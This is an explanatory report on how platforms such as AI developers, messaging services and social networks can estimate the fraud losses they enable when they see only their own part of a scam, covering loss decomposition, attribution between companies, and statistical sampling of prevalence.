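# Estimating the harm a platform enables when it sees only its own side of the transaction

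## What each company in a fraud can see

Online fraud usually involves the services of several companies. A fraudster may find someone through an advertisement or a dating profile, talk to them for weeks on a messaging service, and collect the money through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. Upstream platforms are the companies whose services fraudsters use before any money moves, such as advertising networks, messaging services and AI developers. These platforms do not observe the downstream loss, which is the money that victims later lose. To estimate it, a platform has to combine what it knows about its own service with evidence from banks, public agencies or victims.

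OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a typical case. After a lead from WhatsApp, the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The users ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets, support fake personas, and produce images of passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations. OpenAI could describe this activity in detail but knew very little about the money involved. It inferred from the scammers' communications that the operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and gave the total loss as unknown.

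### One investment scam, from contact to payment

The payments in such a scheme, and several of the steps before them, go through other firms. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of Southeast Asian scam compounds and five victims. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors who had done the messaging. The study covered romance baiting, in which a scammer builds an intimate friendship with the victim over text and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

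The scam begins with a "wrong number" text or a message from a dating or social media profile. The social network has the best view at this stage, because it holds the profile, its registration details, any advertisements, and a list of the people the account contacted. It loses sight of the scam early because workers move promising targets to encrypted messaging apps, partly to avoid the network's detection systems. Workers also drop people who have little money or rarely reply. The network therefore has a long list of contacts but cannot tell which ones led to fraud.

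Persuasion then takes weeks or months. The messaging service can see which accounts are talking and when, but often it cannot read their messages. On Messenger, end-to-end encryption prevents anyone, including Meta, from seeing the content of personal messages, according to Meta's *Connect with confidence*. If a user reports an encrypted conversation, however, recent messages from it go to Meta for review, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. A victim who still trusts the scammer has no reason to report the conversation.

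The AI developer may be able to read more of the conversation than the company that carries it. In each of 34 interviews with insiders from late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues heard that workers used ChatGPT daily. One routine use was to paste in a victim's messages, sometimes the whole chat, and ask for a reply. But the developer does not learn whether the worker sent the reply, and it may know only the victim's first name. Thirty of the 34 insiders also described using VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Scammers may also split their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation.

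Before the large payments begin, ordinary workers must pass a victim whose trust they have won to senior staff, who handle the investment itself. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building. An AI developer could therefore have logs of months of persuasion from one account but no record of the result. Traces of payment can still reach the logs, since the scammers in OpenAI's case asked victims for screenshots of their transfers.

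The bank can see the amount, the date and the receiving account, which the other companies cannot. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), compiled by the trade body for British banks, counts 14,893 investment scam cases in 2025, with 57,213 payments worth £221.5 million. That is nearly four payments and about £14,900 per case. In authorised push payment fraud, where a victim is tricked into making the transfer, the bank can't see where the contact started, so it relies on the victim to say. In 2025 the origin was unknown for 11% of cases, which accounted for 24% of the money.

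When a victim pays in cryptocurrency, the bank may see only a transfer to an exchange that looks much like any other customer's purchase. The exchange sees the coins leave for an outside wallet. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024), which uses another common name for the scheme, counted 240 victims' narratives in which the scammer told the victim to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a particular wallet. Because many blockchains are public, analysts can follow the coins further. *Victim as a Service* (2025) cites an estimate of $75 billion in direct losses between 2020 and 2024, which researchers reached by grouping wallets connected with known scams. The ledger doesn't record the conversation that led to a payment or the software that helped write it.

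Scammers deliberately exploit this division of records. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) describes a scheme in which scammers used ChatGPT to write the opening text message and a link to bring the target to WhatsApp. They then sent the target to Telegram, assigned them the task of liking TikTok videos, and later asked for a cryptocurrency deposit. Meta explains that moving people between services leaves each service with "only a limited view" of the scam.

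### The loss as a product of five factors

The gaps are easier to handle once the loss is in pieces. For any upstream platform and any period,

**loss = number of accounts × share used for fraud × people reached per fraudulent account × conversion rate × average loss per victim**

where the conversion rate is the share of people reached who go on to lose money. This is true by construction. If a platform has *A* accounts, *F* of them fraudulent, and those accounts reach *R* people, of whom *V* lose a total of *L*, then

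*L* = *A* × (*F*/*A*) × (*R*/*F*) × (*V*/*R*) × (*L*/*V*)

and everything on the right cancels except *L*. Take an invented messaging service with 10 million accounts, one in a thousand of them fraudulent. Each fraudulent account reaches 200 people, one in 2,000 of those people pays, and the average victim loses £5,000. The service has 10,000 fraudulent accounts, 2 million people reached, 1,000 victims and a loss of £5 million. The result is an involved loss, the total for all frauds that used the service at any stage, whether or not they would have gone ahead without it.

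An upstream platform knows the first factor from its own records, though one person may hold many accounts and a team of scammers may share one. It can estimate the second on its own by examining a sample of accounts, provided that reviewers can recognise fraud, which can be difficult. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used content filters, the filters flagged none of them, since a friendly conversation looks harmless line by line. How well a platform can estimate the third factor depends on its business. A messaging service can count recipients, while an AI developer has to infer them from whatever the scammers paste or mention, which is how OpenAI arrived at "hundreds". None of these platforms can see conversion or average loss.

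The main risk is taking the factors from different populations. UK Finance puts the average loss from a purchase scam, in which goods never arrive, at £671, compared with about £14,900 for an investment scam. Even a platform that knew it had 1,000 victims, but not which type of scam was involved, could estimate the loss at £0.7 million or £14.9 million. Adding up each account's contacts can also overstate reach, because it counts the same person several times when several workers handle one victim in turn.

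Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a product of this kind to model AI-enabled cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. Experts must estimate the number of attackers from outside, whereas a platform can start from accounts, which it can count. When nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which must lie between zero and one. In fraud, however, even a small difference in a probability can greatly change the estimated loss. Conversion rates of one in 200 and one in 20,000 are both close to zero, but the first implies a hundred times the loss of the second.

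### Ways to fill the gaps

A sampling audit estimates the prevalence of fraud, or of another stated kind of misuse, as a share of all activity on a platform. The platform draws a random sample of its activity, including items it hasn't caught, and reviewers classify each one. Companies more often publish enforcement counts, the number of items they caught and acted on. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres. Such a count can rise because fraud has grown or because detection has improved. It can also include accounts that had no victims. According to Meta, WhatsApp banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025 and caught some of them before the centres had used them.

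Record linkage aims to measure conversion and loss directly. Two organisations match their records of the same person, account or payment. For example, a phone number from a platform's logs might appear in a bank's fraud file with an amount beside it. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* surveyed 12 private exchanges in the United States that already let companies share identifiers such as phone numbers, account numbers and cryptocurrency addresses. Only four of the 12 worked across industries, and none held all the data needed to follow a scam from beginning to end. The exchanges are meant to stop fraud, so the identifiers they hold may be a poor sample for measuring losses even if they are good enough for blocking accounts.

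In a victim survey, researchers ask a sample of the general public whether anyone defrauded them and what they lost. This reaches victims who never told a bank or the police. Aspen Institute cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about one in five US adults, or some 53 million people, had lost money to an online scam. Respondents can often name the app on which they met the scammer, but they can't know whether an AI model wrote the messages.

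Complaint databases contain only the reports victims choose to file. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center estimated that it received over 589,355 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion, according to *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The reporting rate, the share of victims or losses that appears in such a database, is low and poorly known. GAO cites a Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement, and a study in which about 5% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

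Ratio extrapolation multiplies a known quantity by a ratio measured on a smaller or different group. If investigators trace 200 fraudulent accounts to their victims and find an average loss per account, the platform can multiply that average by the number of fraudulent accounts it believes it has. Correcting complaint totals for victims who don't report works the same way, and the correction can be much larger than the reported total. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, estimated that consumers lost as much as $158.3 billion to fraud in 2023, after adjusting for under-reporting. That is 15 times the FBI's figure for scam complaints, though it also covers a wider class of fraud.

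### Who wants the number

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. A rough estimate may be enough to set a safety budget, because a company deciding whether to double its team of fraud reviewers mainly needs to know whether losses are closer to £1 million or £100 million. GAO lists the return on anti-fraud spending among the reasons to estimate losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that AI developers use estimated harm to inform deployment decisions and compare it with limits that they or regulators set. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their own exact figures yet. The FBI doubts that estimating losses is worthwhile, at least for a police force, and told GAO that developing independent estimates would divert resources from disrupting criminal networks.

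Estimates used to assign liability need to be more precise, because they determine who pays. In the United Kingdom, the victim's payment firm and the firm that received the money split the cost of reimbursement equally, under rules described in the Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week*. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that banks have used figures on where fraud originates to argue that technology and telecoms companies should have enforceable duties too. But each sector's share depends on whether fraud is measured by cases or by money lost. In UK Finance's data for 2025, online services account for 66% of authorised push payment fraud cases and telecoms for 17%, but their shares of the money lost are 32% and 28%. Under a levy based on cases, online companies would pay almost four times as much as telecoms companies, while under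 one based on losses they would pay only slightly more.

More than half of the bank transfer scams recorded in 2023 began on Meta's services, according to an article by the British consumer group Which?, *More than half of bank transfer scams originate on Meta*. For investment scams alone, the PSR's *Unmasking How Fraudsters Target UK Consumers In The Digital Age* (2024) attributes £11.6 million of £80.3 million in losses to contact through Meta's platforms. The PSR publishes these figures partly to make consumers wary and partly to push the companies to do more.

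To judge whether a safeguard worked, a platform needs to estimate the change in harm. An estimate that is always too low by half will still correctly show a fall of a third. Delayed reporting is a bigger problem. Victims of investment scams take longer than other victims to realise what has happened, and UK Finance thinks that many of the cases in its 2025 total began before that year. If a platform introduced an effective safeguard in January, reported losses could still rise until December as victims of earlier conversations went to their banks.

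## Choosing which loss to estimate

Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write messages, meets a victim on a social network, and persuades the victim to send $10,000 through a bank, which later refunds $6,000. The AI developer could truthfully put the loss at $10,000 or at $4,000. If the scammer would have taken $8,000 even without the chatbot, it could also say $2,000. These figures measure different things, and the developer has to decide which one to estimate before it starts counting.

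### Involved loss and caused loss

The involved loss here is the full $10,000, because the scammer used the chatbot at some stage. The caused loss is $2,000, the part that would not have occurred without the chatbot. To establish the involved loss, a developer only has to show that the scammer used its model. The caused loss requires an estimate of what the scammer would have done without the model, for instance from an experiment comparing scammers' results with and without it. The involved loss is an upper limit on what a company could prevent by shutting out every fraudster, and the caused loss is closer to what it would really prevent.

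Anyone estimating caused loss must also decide what "unavailable" means. If one developer shuts scammers out and its competitors don't, the scammers can switch to another model and may lose very little. If every chatbot became unavailable, scammers might have to hire translators and writers. Five developers with equally good models could therefore each correctly report a caused loss near zero, even though the five models together cause a large loss.

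### What to count, where and when

Refunds often move a loss from the victim to someone else. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that British victims got back 88% of the money they lost to reimbursable scams between October 2024 and September 2025, or £173 million. That implies a gross loss of about £197 million, of which victims bore about £24 million after refunds. In the United States, according to GAO, federal law generally does not require banks to refund customers whom a scammer has deceived into authorising a payment. The same scam could therefore leave an American victim with a much larger net loss than a British one. The gross loss is usually the better figure for an upstream platform to estimate, because it measures what fraudsters took and doesn't change when a government rewrites its refund rules.

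The British refund rate also covers only the 188,000 claims that fell within the scheme, out of about 269,000 that victims submitted that year. The consumer group Which? points out that the scheme excludes transfers within the same bank and international transfers, which had the largest year-on-year increases in cases. It also surveyed 1,501 adults who had suffered any kind of fraud, including card theft, in the previous two years. Cavaglieri reports in *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms* that a third of them recovered nothing.

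Failed attempts add nothing to the money lost, so a platform that multiplies the number of people scammers targeted by the average loss of those who paid will get an estimate that is far too high. Meta's internal estimate that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day, for example, measures exposure, not loss. Reports of suspicious payments can also overstate losses. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit found $200 billion of impersonation-related suspicious activity in banks' filings for 2021, about 19 times the losses in the FBI's scam complaints for 2023. GAO treats this as a sign that complaints understate the problem, but notes that the filings include duplicates. The filings also record suspicions rather than confirmed losses.

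Lost money is only part of the harm. In a survey of 688 victims for the PSR, 32% said they were less willing to try new payment methods and 48% said they were less likely to shop with an unfamiliar retailer. Victims also lose time and suffer distress, and scams harm the trafficked workers who send the messages. An estimate is clearer if it counts only the money lost and describes the other harms separately. If it also put a monetary value on those harms, the total might depend more on the value chosen for distress than on anything the platform measured.

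The country should normally be the one where the victims live, because surveys and bank records cover victims. A developer's logs are organised by account, and the account holder may be in Cambodia or hidden behind a VPN. The period is harder to choose because a scam has several dates. A total for 2026 could cover conversations that began, payments made or cases reported that year. Payment dates match bank data best. Conversation dates are better for judging a safeguard, but the losses then take months to appear.

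Two careful bodies can reach different totals for the same kind of fraud in the same country and year. For authorised push payment fraud in 2023, the PSR's total was £341 million and UK Finance's was £459.7 million. The PSR says the totals differ mainly because it collected data from 14 banking groups, while UK Finance covers more firms. The PSR also left out cases that banks had not finished investigating.

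### Why companies' totals cannot be added

In the opening example, the AI developer, the social network and the bank were all involved in the same $10,000 loss. If each reports it in full, no one has made a mistake, but their reports add up to $30,000 because the total counts the same money three times.

Reporting caused losses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the scammer couldn't have met the victim without the network or collected the money without the bank. Then the network and the bank each caused the full $10,000 loss. The chatbot caused $2,000, so the reports add up to $22,000 for a $10,000 loss. Where services are interchangeable, as with the five developers above, the sum is too low.

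The companies have to divide the loss to get a total of $10,000. The table shows two ways to do this, with shares rounded to the nearest dollar.

| What each company reports | AI developer | Social network | Bank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involved loss in full | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Caused loss in full | $2,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Equal shares | $3,333 | $3,333 | $3,333 | $10,000 |
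| Shares by contribution | $667 | $4,667 | $4,667 | $10,000 |

Equal shares are simple, and nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. British payment firms already split refunds this way, which the PSR says encourages them to share intelligence and stop or delay risky payments. But each company's share depends on how many companies are on the list. If investigators discover that the scammer also used a second messaging app and a VPN, the developer's share falls from $3,333 to $2,000, although its part in the scam hasn't changed.

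Shares by contribution avoid this when the additional services made no difference to the outcome. In the example, the network and the bank were enough to produce $8,000, so they split that sum. The remaining $2,000 required all three companies, so they split it three ways. Game theorists call the general form of this rule the Shapley value. It gives the chatbot a small share because the scammer could have taken most of the money without it, which seems fair. But the calculation depends on the $8,000, which nobody observed, and every company has reason to argue that the scammer hardly needed its service.

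Banks that argue technology companies should share the cost of fraud are making a claim about contribution. The Payments Association (2026), which represents the payments industry, stresses that scams often begin well before any payment. In 2023, Singapore's government proposed sharing responsibility for phishing losses among financial institutions, telecoms companies and consumers, but not social networks or AI developers.

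The PSR's figures avoid double counting in another way, by assigning each case to a single source. Banks chose from 40 categories, including Facebook, email and "family/friend", based on where the victim believed the scam had started. The shares add up to 100%, but none of the categories is an AI model, so a developer's share would be zero however heavily scammers relied on its product. It is probably best for a developer to publish the involved loss in full and warn readers not to add it to other companies' figures. Dividing the loss is only necessary when someone wants a total for several companies or has to bill them.

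### Meta's one-third estimate

The best-known estimate of a platform's involvement in scams comes from an internal Meta presentation. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in one in three successful American scams. Meta never published the figure, but Jeff Horwitz of Reuters disclosed it that November in an article that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint.

If "involved" has its ordinary meaning, the scammer or the victim used Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp at some point in those scams. The scams may still have begun elsewhere, or could have succeeded without Meta. A phone company or a bank may also have been involved in the same scams, so the share involving other companies could be more than two-thirds.

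Meta's platforms could also account for a third of scams without accounting for a third of the money lost. In Britain, the PSR found that they accounted for 54% of push payment scams in 2023 but only 18% of the money lost. (Reuters mistakenly gives 54% as the share of losses.) Many of the Meta cases were small purchase scams, and the average loss was about £525, compared with nearly £4,000 for scams that began with a phone call or text message. Attributing a third of the $10.55 billion in the FBI's scam complaints for 2023 to Meta gives $3.5 billion. If Meta's share of the money were a third of its share of cases, as in Britain, the figure would be about $1.2 billion.

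The public does not know how Meta's staff made the estimate. Reuters does not describe the data behind it, or how the staff defined a scam or established involvement. A fuller version of the article, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune* in Gulf Times, adds only that the leaked documents came from the finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions and date from 2021 to 2025. Meta's spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud. He also called an estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", but he was referring to a projection of revenue from prohibited advertising, not the one-third figure. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publicly reports how common scams are on its services, so outsiders can't check the estimate against competitors' figures either.

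Other evidence makes a third plausible. Nearly 30% of Americans who reported losing money to a scam in 2025 said it started on social media, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). That figure covers every social network, but it leaves out scams that started elsewhere and reached one of Meta's services later. In the Which? survey, 28% of British victims who had authorised a payment cited Facebook, 17% WhatsApp and 10% Instagram. Meta's combined share was between 28% and 55%, depending on how many victims cited more than one of these. Both sources rely on victims' memories, and the PSR warns that victims sometimes name a later platform instead of the one where the scammer first found them.

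### The missing American total

Calculating a share of all successful American scams also requires knowing the total number, which the federal government doesn't have. GAO found in April 2025 that federal agencies had neither a common definition of a scam nor a government-wide estimate of losses, and it repeated both findings in testimony to a Senate committee in January 2026.

The FBI generally calls it a scam when a criminal persuades the victim to authorise a payment or hand over personal information, and fraud when someone uses an account without permission. The FTC uses the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters to an AI developer because a scammer might use its model to write romantic messages that lead the victim to authorise payments, or to build a fake login page that leads to unauthorised ones.

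At GAO's request, both agencies estimated the scam complaints they had received in 2023. The FBI's estimate was the $10.55 billion mentioned above. The FTC used the categories of impostor, lottery and investment fraud, which often involve victims sending money to a scammer, and arrived at 280,000 complaints and $7.8 billion. The two estimates can't be added because the methods differ and the FBI passes many of its complaints to the FTC's database.

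GAO recommended that the agencies agree on a definition and then produce one national estimate that accounts for unreported scams. It suggested a definition that a Federal Reserve working group published in 2023, "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". The FBI rejected both recommendations. It considered the definition too broad and closer to fraud in general, said it couldn't compel other agencies to adopt one, and argued it couldn't reliably estimate unreported scams. The FTC neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but it objected that the definition didn't fit its legal responsibilities, that each agency had different powers, and that the work would divert resources from law enforcement.

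GAO replied that the agencies were free to write a different definition together, and that without a shared definition they could not compare their data or track progress. It pointed out that the FTC had already published an estimate of fraud losses that allowed for unreported scams. This shows that an agency can make such an estimate, but not that the estimate is reliable. FTC officials had told GAO that reporting rates were unknown and might vary with the size of the loss. GAO answered the complaint about resources by saying that it had asked the FBI to collaborate on an estimate, not to produce one alone.

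The FBI seems to be right that the Federal Reserve's definition would cover most kinds of fraud, but that is a reason to write a narrower one. In June 2026 the FBI said it was waiting for legislation on scams. GAO replied that the agencies could agree on a definition without new legislation. In July all 16 of the report's recommendations, including those on other subjects, were still open.

### Stating the quantity in one sentence

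An AI developer doesn't have to wait for the agencies, as long as it says what it is counting. One sentence can hold all the choices:

> The estimate covers the [involved or caused] loss of money, [before or after] refunds, from [attempted or completed] [kind of fraud] among victims in [countries] who [paid or were first contacted] in [period], where fraudsters used [service] to [purpose]. The loss is counted [in full or as a share].

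For a developer whose models scammers use to write messages, it might read:

The loss to estimate is the involved loss of money, before refunds, from completed romance and investment scams in which the victim authorised the payment. It covers US residents who paid between January and December 2026 and whose scammers used the developer's models to write or translate messages to them. Each loss is counted in full, even if the scammers also used other companies' services.

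To state the caused loss instead, the developer would change "involved" to "caused" and add a comparison, such as "compared with a year in which scammers could use other companies' models but not this developer's".

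## Sampling the platform's own traffic

Once a platform has defined the loss, it can estimate how much of its own activity is fraudulent without outside help. The number of fraudulent accounts it catches is a poor measure, because it can rise while fraud falls. Suppose a service has 1,000 fraudulent accounts one year and catches 40% of them. The next year it has 800 and catches 75%. The number caught rises from 400 to 600, although the number of fraudulent accounts has fallen by a fifth.

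Crude attacks distort the count further. Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, gives the example of a spammer who tries to create a million accounts from one internet address. Facebook quickly removes them all, so they harm nobody, but they add a million to the count. Meta (2026) reported to the EU that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts as a share of daily users rose from about 4% to 5%.

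Other common statistics also leave out what the platform missed. Of the scam advertisements Meta removed in 2025, it removed 92% before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The equivalent rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta also publishes the precision of its enforcement, which it estimates by reviewing a sample of removed content to see how much was removed by mistake.

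User reports are no substitute either. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe daily audits at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. They found only a weak correlation between prevalence and the number of reports that Pinterest confirmed.

### Designing the audit

A sampling audit needs a list of everything reviewers might draw. The list should include accounts the platform banned during the period, or the estimate will cover only fraud by accounts that were not banned. It should also include new items, which may not have risk scores yet. Pinterest, which uses risk scores to choose its sample, gives an unscored item the day's median score so that it can still be selected.

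A platform's list of its own traffic gives a wrong estimate of harm if someone has selectively cleaned it up. Japanese regulators used to search Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to Reuters articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Near the end of this effort, their searches found none for four days. Meta replied that it had also removed the advertisements from its platforms. That is true of those it found, but the search results no longer gave much information about advertisements that used other words. A platform may be unable to list private messages at all. WhatsApp's scam-warning feature, for instance, sends Meta only anonymous totals of warnings and users' responses.

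The platform also has to choose what to count. If 10 of a service's 1,000 accounts belong to scammers, and each scammer sends 500 messages while every other user sends 50, then scammers hold 1% of the accounts but send about 9% of the messages. The loss formula starts from the number of accounts, so the platform should use the 1% figure. An advertising network might prefer to count advertisers, since one advertiser can run thousands of versions of the same scam.

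Social platforms usually weight content by how many people see it. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in air, and explains that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. If item *j* has *C*ⱼ views, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 when it breaks the rules and 0 when it doesn't, then

prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ

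Sampling views gives the share of views that went to violating content, but not the number of people reached, because one person may account for many of the views. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, but this requires combining each user's views. An AI developer has no views to count, but it could give every account the same chance of selection, or sample in proportion to use and then adjust for heavy users' greater chance of being drawn.

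Reviewers then need a definition of fraud, and a platform's own rules may be too narrow. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff concluded that only 23%, or about 34, broke its policies. The rest, including advertisements for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so an audit that followed Meta's rules would not have counted them.

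The platform also has to keep the guide and the training the same to compare periods. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a similar increase for violent content on Facebook. A platform can tell a change in labelling from a change in behaviour by having reviewers relabel part of an old sample under the new guide.

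Two reviewers should label at least some items independently. Pinterest required this for every item in its human reviews, and a further decision whenever they disagreed. When fraud is rare, the overall rate of agreement is nearly meaningless. Suppose two reviewers each mark 100 of 10,000 items as fraud, and 50 of those are the same items. They agree on 99% of the sample, but on only a third of the 150 items that at least one of them marked.

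Language models have made labelling much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that using one cut the cost by about 95%, with accuracy within about 3% of human reviewers'. Pinterest tests the model against examples that its policy experts have labelled, and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Meta said in March 2026 that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence.

### Making rare fraud affordable to measure

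If the true prevalence is *p* and the platform wants a 95% margin of error equal to a fraction *r* of the estimate, a simple random sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

items. For a prevalence of 0.1% and a margin of ±20%, that is about 96,000 items, of which about 96 would be fraudulent. At a prevalence of 1% the platform would need only 9,500 items, and at 0.01% it would need 960,000. In each case it has to find roughly 96 examples of fraud, so most of the cost is in reading legitimate items. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Drawing 100 messages from each of 960 accounts gives a sample of 96,000, but it contains little more information than 960 accounts would, because a scammer's messages tend to be fraudulent together.

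A classifier that scores items by how likely they are to be fraudulent can reduce the number of items a platform has to review. Suppose a platform has 10 million items, 10,000 of them fraudulent, and its classifier flags 80% of the fraudulent items and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. The platform can sample flagged items much more heavily than unflagged ones, then weight each fraudulent item in the sample by the number of items it represents. The table shows a typical result.

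| | Items on the platform | Items sampled | Fraud found | Items each find represents | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57,950 | 3,100 | 428 | 18.7 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,942,050 | 21,900 | 4 | 454 | 1,800 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 25,000 | 432 | | 9,800 |

The estimate is 0.098%, close to the true 0.1%. By the usual approximation, these 25,000 items give the same ±20% margin as 96,000 items drawn at random. Without the weights, the platform would divide 432 by 25,000 and report a prevalence of 1.7%.

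Most of the sample still consists of unflagged items, because most of the uncertainty comes from fraud the classifier missed. Finding one more fraudulent item among them would raise the estimate by almost 5%. The review is expected to find only about four, so the approximation is rough, and a careful platform would calculate an exact interval or review more items.

The saving is smaller if the classifier is less selective. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned, Barnett (2021) uses an invented population resembling YouTube's, where 0.2% of views are of videos that break the rules. YouTube divides views into five groups, four by risk score and one for videos without a score. In Barnett's example, the highest-risk group holds 1% of views and receives 6.4% of a daily sample of 4,000, but only 5% of the group's views are of videos that break the rules.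 The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to match that, so the grouping reduces the number of views to review by about 40%.

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, instead of dividing items into groups. When estimating prevalence, it divides by that chance to correct for the uneven sampling. For three kinds of violation, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone. The improvement in precision can be smaller, because a violating item with a low score gets a large weight if it is sampled. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each kind of violation, and can detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. Dobi and colleagues add that labelling mistakes and changes in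 the mix of topics, which a larger sample won't fix, often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does.

A platform can also estimate how many items break its rules from the scores of all its items. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) proposes labelling a small subset to learn how often items with each score break the rules, then applying those rates to the rest. This needs few labels, but the estimate depends heavily on the violation rate among low-scoring items. Most items score low, and the subset may contain hardly any violations among them.

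### When reviewers find nothing

A small audit of a rare fraud may find no examples. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance that *n* random items contain no fraud is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest prevalence reasonably compatible with finding nothing. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives this exact 95% confidence limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large samples it is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

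If an AI developer reviews 3,000 random accounts and finds no scammers, up to 0.1% of its accounts could still belong to scammers, which would be 10,000 out of 10 million. This limit, 3/*n* for a sample of *n* accounts, assumes that reviewers recognise fraud whenever they see it. If they recognise only half of it, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The rule also shows why a platform shouldn't put nearly all its reviewing effort into flagged items. If reviewers in the example above had checked only 1,000 unflagged items and found no fraud, as many as 0.3% of the unflagged items, or about 30,000, could still be fraudulent. That is nearly four times the number of fraudulent items among the flagged ones.

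### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

It would be cheaper to skip the reviewers and report the share of items that the classifier flags. In the example, however, that share is 0.58%, nearly six times the true prevalence. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of fraudulent items it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of legitimate items it leaves alone, is 99.5%. The flagged share is therefore

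0.80 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999 = 0.0058

and most of it comes from the second term, the mistakes about legitimate items.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for the same problem in medical tests, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive by solving that equation for the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

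With the unrounded flagged share of 0.005795, this gives

(0.005795 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000795 / 0.795 = 0.001

which is the correct 0.1%.

The correction gives the true prevalence here because the example supplies the exact error rates. If the platform believed that specificity was 99.6%, it would calculate a prevalence of 0.23%, more than double the true figure. If it believed 99.4%, the result would be slightly below zero. To know the specificity precisely enough to estimate prevalence within ±20%, it would have to test the classifier on about 750,000 items known to be legitimate, almost eight times as many as in the simple random sample it was trying to avoid.

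Medical studies have run into this difficulty at much higher prevalences. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reports that 1.5% of people tested positive in a 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, while the test's measured false positive rate was 0.5%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that the data could not rule out a true prevalence of zero.

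The error rates also have to apply to current traffic. A platform that tests its classifier on scams it has already caught will probably overestimate sensitivity, because those scams are likely to be easier to detect than the ones it missed. Scammers also change their methods, so last year's error rates may not hold.

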